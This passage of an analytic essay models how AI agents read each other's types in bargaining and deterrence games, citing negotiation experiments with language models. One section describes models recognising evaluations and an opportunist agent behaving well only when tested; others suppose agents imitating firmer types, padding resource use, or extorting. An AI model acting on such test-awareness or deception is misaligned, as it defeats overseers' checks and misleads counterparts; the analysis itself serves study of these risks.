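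Only yielding types look yielding, so A demands 0.9 from any B that does. A yielding B therefore gets 0.1 if it doesn't imitate, and 0.4 − *k* if it imitates and A responds with the cautious demand of 0.6.

If *k* is above 0.3, a yielding B that imitates a firm one gets less than 0.1 even when the imitation works. Only firm types then look firm, so A can demand the most that each type will accept, and nobody fights.

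Now let *k* be below 0.3 and let 30 percent of Bs be yielding. Even if every yielding B imitates, A thinks a firm-looking B is only 30 percent likely to be yielding, which is below the threshold, so A makes the cautious demand. A yielding B therefore always gains by imitating, so every B looks firm and A learns nothing. Nobody fights, but nobody would have fought without reading either, and each yielding B has wasted *k*.

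If half of Bs are yielding, only some of the yielding Bs imitate firm ones, and A makes the bold demand of firm-looking Bs only some of the time. Suppose *k* = 0.1. If no yielding B imitated, A would trust firm looks and demand 0.6, so a yielding B could gain by imitating, getting 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 instead of 0.1. If all of them imitated, A would put the chance that a firm-looking B is yielding at one half and demand 0.9. Imitators would then get 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, which is less than the 0.1 they would get without imitating.

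The share that imitates, *m*, has to leave A indifferent between its two demands, which means that exactly 40 percent of firm-looking Bs must be yielding:

0.5*m* / (0.5 + 0.5*m*) = 0.4, so *m* = 2/3.

The probability *h* that A makes the bold demand of a firm-looking B has to leave a yielding B indifferent between imitating and not:

0.1*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*) − 0.1 = 0.1, so *h* = 2/3.

A and B fight when B really is firm and A makes the bold demand, which happens with probability 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. Without reading B, A would demand 0.9 from everyone and fight half the time.

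| Half of Bs are yielding | Chance of conflict | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Reading, *k* = 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Reading, *k* above 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When *k* = 0.1, reading prevents a third of the fights but leaves neither side better off. Each fight wastes a total of 0.2 between the two agents, and reading prevents a fight in one sixth of encounters, so it saves an average of 1/30 per encounter. But one third of all Bs are imitators who each spend 0.1 on imitation, an average of 1/30 per encounter, which cancels the saving.

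When the proportion *q* of yielding Bs is above 0.4 and *k* is at most 0.3, the chance of conflict is (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*/0.3). At *k* = 0 the chance is 1 − *q*, the same as without reading, which fits Fearon's finding that announcements with no penalty for bluffing change nothing. The chance falls linearly as *k* rises and reaches zero at *k* = 0.3.

Economists call conduct of this kind a costly signal, but the cost to an honest sender doesn't make the signal more reliable. The signal is fully reliable when faking it would cost the dishonest type more than it could gain. It should also cost the honest type little, and in this game it has to be free, because a firm B gets 0.4 whether or not A recognises that it is firm, and would pay nothing to prove it. So an assessor who sees B buy one day of processor time at a high price should not yet be convinced that B is firm. More than three days of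 such purchases would be convincing, as long as the stakes of the dispute stay the same. If the block became twice as valuable to both types and the price of spare time did not change, the same purchases would be only half as convincing.

These results also depend on A correctly allowing for imitation. If A believed every B that looked firm, all yielding Bs would imitate firm ones, A would always demand 0.6, and there would be no fights. A would get 0.6 instead of an average of 0.65. If A instead dismissed every sign of firmness as fake, it would demand 0.9 from everyone and fight half the time. Overestimating how much others deceive can therefore cause fights that a more gullible agent would avoid.

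### Learning over repeated disputes

When A expected two disputes and thought B 30 percent likely to be yielding, A gained by opening with the bold demand to find out B's type. That calculation assumed that B answered each demand without thinking about the next one. A yielding B that thinks ahead will fight, because fighting and accepting a demand of 0.9 are both worth 0.1 to it, and it gains 0.3 in the second dispute if A mistakes it for a firm type. Both types then fight the bold demand, so A gets 0.4, learns nothing, and makes the cautious demand next time. Its total is 1.0, compared with 1.2 if it had made the cautious demand both times.

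A smaller first demand also fails to reveal B's type. A yielding B will stop posing as firm only if the demand leaves it at least 0.3 more than fighting would, or 0.4 in total. A can therefore demand at most 0.6, but a firm B would accept that too, so acceptance doesn't show A which type it faces.

The same problem is well known in pricing. A seller meets the same buyer repeatedly and knows only the probabilities of the buyer's possible valuations. The seller commits in advance to a rule that sets each price from the buyer's past responses. If the buyer is patient and thinks ahead, no such rule earns more on average than charging the best single price every time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this result the No Learning Theorem.

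In one of their examples, the buyer values the item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best single price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. Suppose the seller plays two rounds and tries to learn the buyer's value by asking 96 first, then dropping to 35 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains nothing by paying 96, but gains 61 by refusing and paying 35 later. So everyone refuses in the first round, and the seller earns about 23 on average over both rounds, instead of the 64 it would earn by asking 96 each time.

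The base game is a pricing problem of this kind, in which the price is the demand B must meet to avoid a fight. A firm B will concede up to 0.6 and a yielding B up to 0.9. Testing B would not be worthwhile for A even if A could make a binding promise to go easy on a B that reveals itself. Over two disputes, a yielding B can get 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 by fighting once and then passing for firm, so A can take at most 1.5 from it. A firm B fights the first time, which leaves A with 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. With *q* at 0.3, A's average is 1.15, less than the 1.2 it gets by demanding 0.6 both times.

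Albert and colleagues show, however, that pricing is an unusual case. They keep the same three buyers but allow only prices of 22, 40 and 61. The best fixed policy is now a random price that averages 35, which the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw. This earns about 23.3 per round. The seller can do better by asking 61 first, then keeping that price if the buyer accepts and switching to the random price if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 would give up 35 by refusing at first and save only 26 later, so it accepts. The seller's average rises to about 26.2. Learning works here because the buyer loses more by hiding its value than it gains, as did imitators with *k* above 0.3.

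For Stackelberg games in general, Albert and colleagues give a condition under which a leader can gain by learning, even from a fully strategic follower. Some group of follower types must respond to the leader's best fixed policy with actions that no other type would choose, and the leader must prefer a different policy when facing only that group. The leader can then play the fixed policy for many rounds and use what it has learned only in the last one. To pass for another type, a follower would have to choose worse actions in all the earlier rounds, and in a long enough game it would lose more than it could gain in the last round.

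They tested the condition on randomly generated games. It held in 33% to 73% of games with two types of follower, depending on the number of actions, and in 60% to 99% with five types. Learning can also work in some games that fail the condition, including the one with restricted prices. But in a random game the types have unrelated preferences, whereas in many real disputes every type wants the same thing and they differ only in how much they want it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often A could learn from B. A's prospects are probably better when several things are at stake and different types want different ones, for example if a firm B needs the morning hours and a yielding B would rather have more memory.

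Albert and colleagues assume throughout that the leader can commit to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, a follower has to expect the leader to immediately exploit anything the follower reveals. This leads to what economists call the ratchet effect, in which an agent deliberately produces less because producing a lot in one period would bring a more demanding target in the next. In the data centre, B might finish its forecast with half its allocation and then run pointless jobs on the rest, because it expects A to claim any hours it leaves idle. Anyone reading B's usage would then overestimate how much B needs. A could get a more accurate record by committing not to use this month's figures against B next month, but B would need a good reason to believe that commitment.

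### Noticing that something is wrong

A may be able to tell that it is being misled without working out how. If half of Bs yield and *k* is 0.1, five sixths of all Bs look firm, although A knows that only half are firm. A can infer from this mismatch that some Bs are imitating, but it can't tell which ones.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) build a detector on this idea for an agent whose opponent reasons one step further than it can. In their experiment, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money in each of twelve rounds, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver assumes that the sender is either selfish, and will raise its offers after refusals, or random, in which case refusing is pointless. The deceptive sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a generous offer that a selfish sender would almost never make, which convinces the receiver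 that the sender is random, and then it lowers its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

For each type of sender the receiver knows about, the detector checks whether the offers look typical of that type and whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range expected from it. The first check partly relies on how well a standard compression program can shorten the offers, since repetitive offers compress better than random ones. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model and stops cooperating for good, which hurts both of them. A sender that anticipated this had to vary its offers and be more generous, which narrowed the gap in earnings.

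A sensitive detector also raises false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver sometimes mistook a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and earned less money than it could have. Some settings also left it worse off against a deceiver than having no detector, in some cases by more than half. An alarm means only that B fits none of A's models. An honest agent with unfamiliar values can also set it off, so if A responds to every alarm by fighting, it will fight some agents that never tried to deceive it.

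### Agents that recognise a test

An assessor often has to rely on tests, because real disputes are rare and damaging. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that some language models can recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. This weakens good behaviour as evidence, because a model with harmful aims could behave well only when it believes someone is checking. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model has anything to hide, since one with harmless aims may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

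In the guard example, suppose A leaves the block unguarded as a test. A contented B tries to take it 5 percent of the time and an opportunist 95 percent. If A initially thinks the two are equally likely, one night without an attempt lowers the probability that B is an opportunist to 5 percent. Now suppose an opportunist recognises nine tests in ten and behaves like a contented B in those. It then tries to take the block in only 14 percent of tests, and A needs about 30 nights without an attempt to reach the same confidence. If an opportunist recognises every test, A cannot tell the two types apart however many tests it runs.

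Even the figure of 30 assumes that the opportunist has a fresh chance of being fooled each night. If some fixed feature reveals the test, such as a block that is unguarded only when an evaluator is logged in, repeating the test adds nothing. A would learn more from varying the tests or from B's record in ordinary work, where B would have to give something up every day to keep up a pretence. Uncertainty can also help A, because a B that can't rule out a test may leave a real unguarded block alone. That restraint would be evidence of how likely B thinks a test is, and could end as soon as B became sure that nobody was watching.

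## Deciding what to offer: how inference changes bargaining

After watching B and allowing for disguise as well as it can, A reads B as either firm or yielding. Reading accuracy, *a*, is the probability that a reading identifies an agent's true type. A reading is no better than a coin toss at *a* = 0.5 and is always right at *a* = 1.

Adding *a* to the base game shows how A's demand and the resulting risk of conflict change as A gets better at reading B's type. The numbers illustrate a mechanism in a model built on Fearon's and are not estimates of how often real agents fight. The calculations are based on the assumptions that A reads both types equally accurately, that A knows how accurate it is, and that B does not try to imitate the other type.

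### From a reading to a demand

A gains by demanding 0.9 if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to be yielding, and by demanding 0.6 otherwise. A reading therefore matters only if it moves A's belief across that threshold. If a proportion *q* of Bs are yielding, the probability that a B which A reads as yielding really is yielding is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)).

Suppose 30 percent of Bs are yielding. Without a reading, A demands 0.6 from everyone and nobody fights. If A gets readings that are right 60 percent of the time, then out of 100 Bs it reads 18 of the 30 yielding ones as yielding, but also 28 of the 70 firm ones. Only 18 of those 46, or 39 percent, are yielding, so A ignores the reading and still demands 0.6 from everyone, and nobody fights.

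With an accuracy of 0.7, A classifies 21 yielding Bs and 21 firm Bs as yielding. Because half of these 42 would actually yield, A demands 0.9 from all of them. The 21 firm Bs then fight, although none of them fought when A had less information.

The switch comes at *a* = 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. Just past that point, A misreads about 39 percent of firm Bs, who make up 70 percent of the population, so the chance of conflict jumps from zero to about 27 percent. As accuracy improves further, the chance of conflict falls, to 14 percent at an accuracy of 0.8, but it reaches zero only when A never makes a mistake.

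If half of Bs are yielding, the same readings make conflict less likely. Without a reading, A demands 0.9 from everyone and half of them fight. A reading helps A identify the firm Bs, from whom it would do better to demand less. If A reads B as firm, the probability that B is yielding is 1 − *a*, which falls below the threshold once *a* passes 0.6. A then demands 0.6 from those Bs, and the chance of conflict drops from 50 percent to about 20 percent.

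| Reading accuracy | Chance of conflict if 30% of Bs are yielding | Chance of conflict if 50% of Bs are yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.58 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 27% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In both columns, once A acts on its readings, the probability of a fight is (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), the chance that B is firm and A misreads it. The columns differ in how much conflict there is without reading. If *q* is below 0.4, an uninformed A is cautious with everyone and there is no conflict, so reading can cause fights but not prevent any. If *q* is above 0.4, an uninformed A is bold with everyone and already fights every firm B, so reading cannot make conflict more likely. An assessor should therefore first ask what A would demand without any reading.

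When yielding types are rarer, A needs more accurate readings before it will act on them. If 10 percent of Bs are yielding types, A starts acting on its readings at an accuracy of 0.86, and conflict peaks at about 13 percent. The jumps are sudden because the model has only two types and a single value for A's loss from fighting. Across many pairs of agents with different losses, the thresholds would differ and the jumps would become gradual changes.

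### Which mistakes lead to fights

A can misread B in two ways. If A mistakes a yielding B for a firm one, it asks for 0.6 when it could have had 0.9. A loses 0.3, but B accepts and they don't fight. If A mistakes a firm B for a yielding one, A loses only 0.2, but the mistake starts a fight. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these mistakes an agent tends to make.

In a population where 30 percent of Bs are yielding, A could use either of two readers. The first is right 80 percent of the time about each type. With it, A fights in 14 percent of disputes and earns an average of 0.644. The second calls B yielding only on strong evidence, so it spots just half of the yielding Bs but misreads only 2 percent of the firm ones. With it, A fights in 1.4 percent of disputes and earns an average of 0.642. Because the payoffs are almost the same, A has little reason of its own to prefer the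 second reader, so if the data centre's operator wants fewer fights, the operator may have to require A to use it.

A's own losses are also a poor guide to whether it is reading too confidently. Suppose A believes its accuracy is 0.8 when it is 0.6. In the same population, it makes bold demands that it should not make, and conflict rises from zero to 28 percent. But A's average payoff falls only from 0.6 to 0.598, so an agent that learned only from its own payoffs would take a very long time to notice the error.

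Overconfidence can also reduce fighting. Suppose half of Bs are yielding and A's true accuracy is 0.55. A well-calibrated A ignores its readings and fights half the time. An A that overrates its readings avoids fighting the Bs it reads as firm, so it fights only 22.5 percent of the time but does slightly worse for itself on average.

### Who gains from better reading

Perfect reading ends conflict in the base game, and A keeps everything it adds.

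| | A's average payoff | Yielding B's payoff | Firm B's payoff | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% yielding, no reading | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 30% yielding, accuracy 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 30% yielding, perfect reading | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50% yielding, no reading | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 50% yielding, accuracy 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 50% yielding, perfect reading | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

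When 30 percent of Bs are yielding types, A's ability to read B's type perfectly does not raise the two sides' combined payoff. They already shared the whole prize without fighting, and perfect reading only moves 0.3 of it from each yielding B to A, cutting that B's share from 0.4 to 0.1. Imperfect reading lowers the combined payoff because it leads to fights. At an accuracy of 0.8, A gains 0.044 per dispute while Bs lose an average of 0.072, and the fights destroy the remaining 0.028.

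If half of Bs are yielding, perfect reading saves the 0.1 per dispute that was previously lost to fights, and A gets all of it. A yielding B in this population benefits only from A's mistakes. It gets 0.16 when A is right 80 percent of the time, and it does best, at about 0.22, when A's reading is just accurate enough for A to act on.

A firm B gets 0.4 whatever A knows, because A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and can push each type down to what it would get from fighting. If B made the demand instead, it would know that A gets 0.4 from a fight, so either type of B would offer A 0.4 and keep 0.6, and nobody would fight. The operator could therefore end conflict in the base game without any reading, by letting the party with the secret make the offer. A would object, since it would get 0.4 instead of 0.6 or more. The arrangement also relies on A having no secret of its own.

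### When both sides have private values

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, they may be unable to avoid losing some of the possible gains from trade, however they bargain.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' claims about their values into a decision to trade and a payment. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether any mechanism could have all of these properties:

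- It is incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- It is individually rational, meaning that neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- It balances its budget, so no outsider has to add money.
- It is efficient, so the parties trade whenever trade would benefit them.

*Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) restates the conditions under which the answer is no. Each party's value must have a positive probability density across some interval, and the two intervals must overlap. The theorem also assumes the values are independent. It covers haggling as well as formal procedures, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining process, there is a mechanism with the same results in which the parties report their values honestly.

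Suppose A already holds the block of processors and B wants to buy it. The block could be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to each of them, with every value equally likely. Say it is worth $4,000 to A and $7,000 to B, so they should trade. B has a reason to understate its value if doing so would lower the price. To remove that reason, B can pay the lowest value it could have claimed and still secured the deal, which is $4,000. By the same reasoning, A must receive the highest value it could have claimed and still secured the deal, which is $7,000. Someone else has to supply the $3,000 difference.

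The shortfall averages about $1,667 over all pairs of values, including those that lead to no trade. Other rules can change the shortfall in particular cases, but none can reduce the average while keeping both parties honest, willing to take part and certain to trade whenever both would benefit. Without a subsidy, even the best available rules forbid some worthwhile trades. In this example they allow a sale only if the block is worth at least $2,500 more to B than to A. The parties then keep 84 percent of the possible gains but miss 44 percent of the deals that would have benefited both, mostly those with little at stake.

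Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism keeps at least half of the possible gains, whatever the two distributions of values, and that for some distributions no mechanism keeps more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 32 and 74 percent of the gains. The guarantee applies to mechanisms designed with full knowledge of both distributions, so two agents haggling freely could do worse.

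Reading can get around the theorem even if it reveals only one party's value. If A knows exactly what the block is worth to B, A can ask for that amount, or a cent less, whenever the block is worth less to A. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and A takes nearly all of the gain. If B names the price instead, A's knowledge doesn't help, because B still has to guess what A will accept. One known value is enough only if the party whose value is still secret makes the offer, as in the base game.

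Partial knowledge can help both sides. Suppose A names the price and knows nothing about B except the range. A's best price is halfway between its own value and $10,000, and on average the parties keep 75 percent of the possible gains. Now let A learn, without error, whether B's value is above or below $5,000. If it is above, A's best price stays the same. If it is below, B would never have paid the old price, so A asks for less and sometimes makes a sale. The parties now keep 84 percent of the possible gains on average, and neither is worse off.

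This differs from the 30 percent case in the base game because the reading in the sale makes A less demanding towards some Bs and no more demanding towards the rest, whereas in the 30 percent case it makes A more demanding towards some and less demanding towards none. An assessor can ask whether any reading makes A more or less demanding, and towards which Bs, even where the numbers are unknown.

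Agents with private values can sometimes avoid fighting. If both know that A would win half the time, an equal split gives each 0.5, which every type in the base game prefers to fighting. The operator could impose that split without knowing anyone's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies when the parties cannot be sure there is a deal that would suit both, as when one already holds the block and they are deciding only whether to transfer it.

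### Knowing one's own stakes

An agent may also be unsure how much it values the prize. For example, a company's agent might have only a rough idea of what the block is worth to the company. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) examine what happens when such parties learn more about their own stakes while those stakes stay private. Their game has no offers, and both sides escalate until one gives in or a random disaster leaves both with nothing. The side that gives in gets 1, and the side that prevails gets 1 plus the value it places on prevailing.

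If the two sides start out alike, better self-knowledge makes peace more likely and raises both sides' expected payoffs. A party gives in sooner if it discovers it has little to gain, and holds out longer if it discovers it has much to gain. The first effect is stronger because the confrontation ends as soon as either side gives in. Suppose the benefit of prevailing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Sorokin and Winter's equilibrium formula then gives a risk of disaster of about 13 percent if each side knows its own benefit exactly, and one that approaches 20 percent if each knows only the average.

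Raising the stakes has the opposite effect. Doubling every possible benefit in this example raises the risk from 13 percent to about 21.

The result is less reassuring when only one side learns more. If the two sides start out even, a small improvement in one side's knowledge still promotes peace, but its initial effect is half that of improving both sides' knowledge. If the sides already differ, even a small improvement for one of them can make disaster more likely. As in the base game, an assessor needs to know the starting point to predict the effect of better information.

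### What language models do with a reading

The base game assumes that A turns what it knows into the most profitable demand. Current language models often fail to do this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn preferences, and some also received a ranked summary of the other side's. They ran 100 trials of each arrangement. On the scale below, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

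| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's decline was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of the gain an informed party should make in the base game. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost exactly as much, but failed negotiations did not rise as they had in the original experiment.

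In their written reasoning, informed agents soon identified most of the other side's main priorities and which direction it preferred on each, but they tended to concede on those priorities without getting much in return. Final prices followed the first price mentioned far more closely than they followed either side's preferences. Cosentino and colleagues also had agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and informed Qwen agents failed to agree in 20 percent of trials, compared with 13 percent without this step.

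Information did improve the deals overall. When both sides had it, their agreements came closer to the point where neither could do better without the other doing worse. The instructions may partly explain who benefited. Every agent was told that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider reasonable offers, which could encourage an agent to accommodate wishes it knows about. Informed agents were also explicitly advised to offer the other side just enough to get it to accept, but they mostly failed to do so.

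Models do less well when they have to infer the other side's preferences from the conversation than when they are given them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations between agents from two model families. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, and each agent had a private table of points. On one issue both agents wanted the same setting, so they only had to notice that they agreed.

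The agents reached a deal in 96.2 percent of negotiations, but on average lost 20.5 percent of the joint value available. In 76.6 percent of deals, they missed the best setting on the issue where their interests coincided. Li and colleagues found that a package picked at random from those both sides would accept lost 24.1 percent of the value and missed that setting about as often. So negotiations could look polite and successful even though neither agent had worked out what the other wanted.

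When asked afterwards to name the other side's top priority, a model was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Its estimates of the other side's walk-away point were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. That error is worrying for the base game, where B's walk-away point is what A needs to know.

Li and colleagues also found a systematic source of error. They gave a model the same transcript twice and changed only the model's own table of points. The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 percent when its table was the reverse. It was partly reading its own values into the other agent. If models judge willingness to fight in the same way, an agent that would give way itself will tend to mistake firm agents for yielding ones, and that mistake starts fights. This remains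 a conjecture, because the experiment tested priorities among issues.

Negotiators lost 20.0 percent of the joint value in the half of the negotiations where their inferences were more accurate, only slightly less than the 21.3 percent they lost in the other half. They found the shared interest in 26.7 percent of deals in the more accurate half, compared with 18.8 percent in the other. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiations, so they cannot tell whether it caused the difference.

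### Where modelling the opponent helped

Other experiments show gains when software outside the model keeps track of estimates of what each party wants. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1 agents negotiate over building a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals suited all six parties. In the new method, GPT-4.1 identifies what each party claims to want, and a separate program uses those claims and the party's offers to update the probabilities of its possible preferences.

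Across 500 runs, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal acceptable to all six parties was 37 percent with no explicit modelling, 46 percent when only the leading party used the method, and 62 percent when everyone did. A version that used only the offers and ignored what the parties said reached 56 percent, so most of the improvement came from systematic updating.

Asking GPT-4.1 to estimate the other parties' scores directly worked less well. The leading party's estimates were nearly as accurate as those from the new method, but when all six parties estimated this way, they reached full agreement in only 32 percent of runs, less often than with no modelling. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that a model can represent the other side fairly accurately and still bargain badly.

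These gains come from finding a deal that everyone can accept, and Konishi and colleagues do not report whether an agent with better readings won a larger share. Their method assumes that the parties mostly tell the truth, so a yielding B that learned to talk like a firm one would produce a wrong reading.

Some models extract more from softer opponents. In the 15,000 price negotiations of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, then made large concessions. It captured 88 percent of the gains from trade when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 percent when selling to another copy of itself. The researchers see this strategy as a way of discovering what each buyer will pay. But a seller could get similar results without assessing the buyer, by always opening high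 and conceding at the same pace, because a buyer that gives in early will pay more.

o3 bargained hard, yet when a deal was possible it reached one 98.0 percent of the time as a buyer and 95.6 percent as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, closed only 86.4 percent. On this evidence, a more forceful negotiator need not cause more breakdowns, but it can push a weaker one into a bad deal. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations.

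Uncertainty about the world can also keep negotiators from reaching a good deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a supply contract and then carry it out as prices changed and goods spoiled. When conditions were stable, the models usually found contracts that benefited both sides. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings found such contracts, and a simple program that lowered its demands as the deadline approached did better. The agents also broke their contracts in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, so an assessor cannot assume that a signed deal settles the dispute.

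### How far the results carry over to stronger agents

Models' failure to use what they infer about a counterpart may be temporary. The models that these studies name, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all date from 2025 (Li and colleagues do not name theirs), and developers have since released much stronger ones. Even among models of about the same age, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ greatly in bargaining skill, and Konishi and colleagues improved results without changing the model.

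If stronger agents learn to exploit what they know, the base game will describe them better than it describes the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment. A seller that grants a buyer's wishes negotiates poorly but is seldom dangerous. An agent that demands 0.9 when it sees signs of weakness will do well against yielding agents, but it will fight firm agents that it mistakes for yielding ones. Conflict could therefore become more likely as agents get better at exploiting their judgments of each other, even if those judgments also become somewhat more accurate.

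None of these experiments tests that possibility, because an agent that failed to agree went without a deal but could not attack the other side or lose anything it already had. A more direct test would have models play the base game with readings of known accuracy and vary both that accuracy and the proportion of yielding opponents. If the models bargained as the theory predicts, then as accuracy increased, conflict would rise and then fall when few opponents were yielding, and only fall when many were.

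## Setting a threat: how inference changes deterrence

Besides making offers, A can threaten to punish B for taking the processors. Whether the threat works depends on what B would mind losing, so A has to infer B's values to choose a threat, just as it does to choose a demand.

A threat deters B if B would gain less by acting than it expects to lose through punishment:

*g* < *p* × *L*,

where *g* is B's gain from acting, *p* is the probability B assigns to punishment, and *L* is the loss as B values it.

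Suppose taking the block is worth 0.3 to B, and A threatens to delete B's archive of past forecasts if B takes it. B thinks A is 80 percent likely to follow through. If the archive is worth 0.5 to B, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and B leaves the block alone. If the archive is worth 0.1, the expected loss is 0.08, and B takes the block. A would delete the same files in both cases, so A can't tell from inspecting the archive whether the threat will work.

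The condition assumes that B won't be punished if it leaves the block alone. Suppose instead that A sometimes blames the wrong tenant, and B expects to lose the archive 30 percent of the time even if it doesn't take the block. Taking the block then raises the chance of punishment by only 50 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 0.25, which is less than the gain of 0.3, so B is not deterred. A could restore deterrence by getting better at identifying culprits, without making the punishment harsher.

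### Choosing what to threaten

Suppose half of Bs value their archive at 0.5 and their place in the queue for fast storage at 0.1, and the other half value them the other way round. If A can threaten only one of these assets and must guess which, it deters half of Bs. The other half take the block, and A carries out its threat against 80 percent of those, or 40 percent of all Bs. If A can identify the asset B values more with 80 percent accuracy, only 20 percent of Bs take the block, and A punishes 16 percent of all Bs. Unlike in the base game, there is no accuracy threshold, and every improvement in accuracy makes conflict less likely.

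A could avoid the problem by threatening both assets, if B found that equally believable. But a larger punishment often takes more resources to carry out, and B may doubt it more. If B thinks A is only 40 percent likely to destroy both, B's expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is too small to deter it.

B has a reason to mislead A about which asset matters. In the folk tale, Br'er Rabbit begs the fox to do anything except throw him into the briar patch, where he grew up. If B convincingly pretends to dread losing the asset it values at 0.1, it can take the block, gain 0.3, and expect to lose only 0.08.

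### The same knowledge helps an extortionist

Now suppose A has nothing to protect and only wants payment. It threatens to destroy one of B's two assets unless B pays, and B still thinks A is 80 percent likely to follow through. B will pay up to 0.4 to protect the asset it values at 0.5, but only up to 0.08 to protect the other.

A can demand 0.08, which every B will pay, or 0.4, which B will pay only if A has picked the right asset. Suppose A loses 0.6 by carrying out the threat. With reading accuracy *a*, the larger demand gives A an average of 0.4*a* − 0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − *a*), which exceeds 0.08 when *a* is above about 0.64.

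| Reading accuracy | A's demand | Chance that A carries out the threat | A's average gain | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.08 | 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 28% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 16% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The risk of conflict jumps and then falls as accuracy improves, as it did in the base game when few Bs were yielding. B loses more with each improvement, even after the risk starts to fall. An assessor therefore needs to know why A wants the reading, because raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.65 makes conflict less likely if A is guarding a block and more likely if A is extorting payment.

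Agents that expect extortion have good reason to hide what they value most, even from agents that would use the knowledge only to avoid conflict. Some researchers have proposed surrogate goals, which designers would give an agent so that threats target those goals instead of what it otherwise values. Being readable can also protect an agent if it reveals that the agent never gives in to threats, because others would then lose by threatening it.

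### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

So far B has simply believed that A would follow through 80 percent of the time. But once B has refused to pay, carrying out the threat leaves A 0.6 worse off. If B knew A's values exactly and expected no further dealings with it, B would conclude that A was bluffing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated this reluctance to follow through as the defining difficulty of threats. He also noted that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. The target knows that the threatener hopes never to carry out the threat.

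Schelling's remedies include giving up the ability to back down, leaving part of the outcome to chance, and appearing to be the kind of agent that would follow through regardless. The last depends on the other side's uncertainty. If B can't tell whether A enjoys punishing people, A can deter B even if A is actually mild.

### A reputation that rests on doubt

Economists studied how much difference such a doubt can make using the example of a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. In the data-centre version, B has processors to protect, and other tenants arrive one at a time and decide whether to try to take them. A challenger gets 0 if it stays away, *b* if it tries and B gives way, and *b* − 1 if it tries and B fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. If B is the yielding type, it gets 0 when it gives way, loses 1 when it fights, and gains more than 1 whenever a challenger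 stays away.

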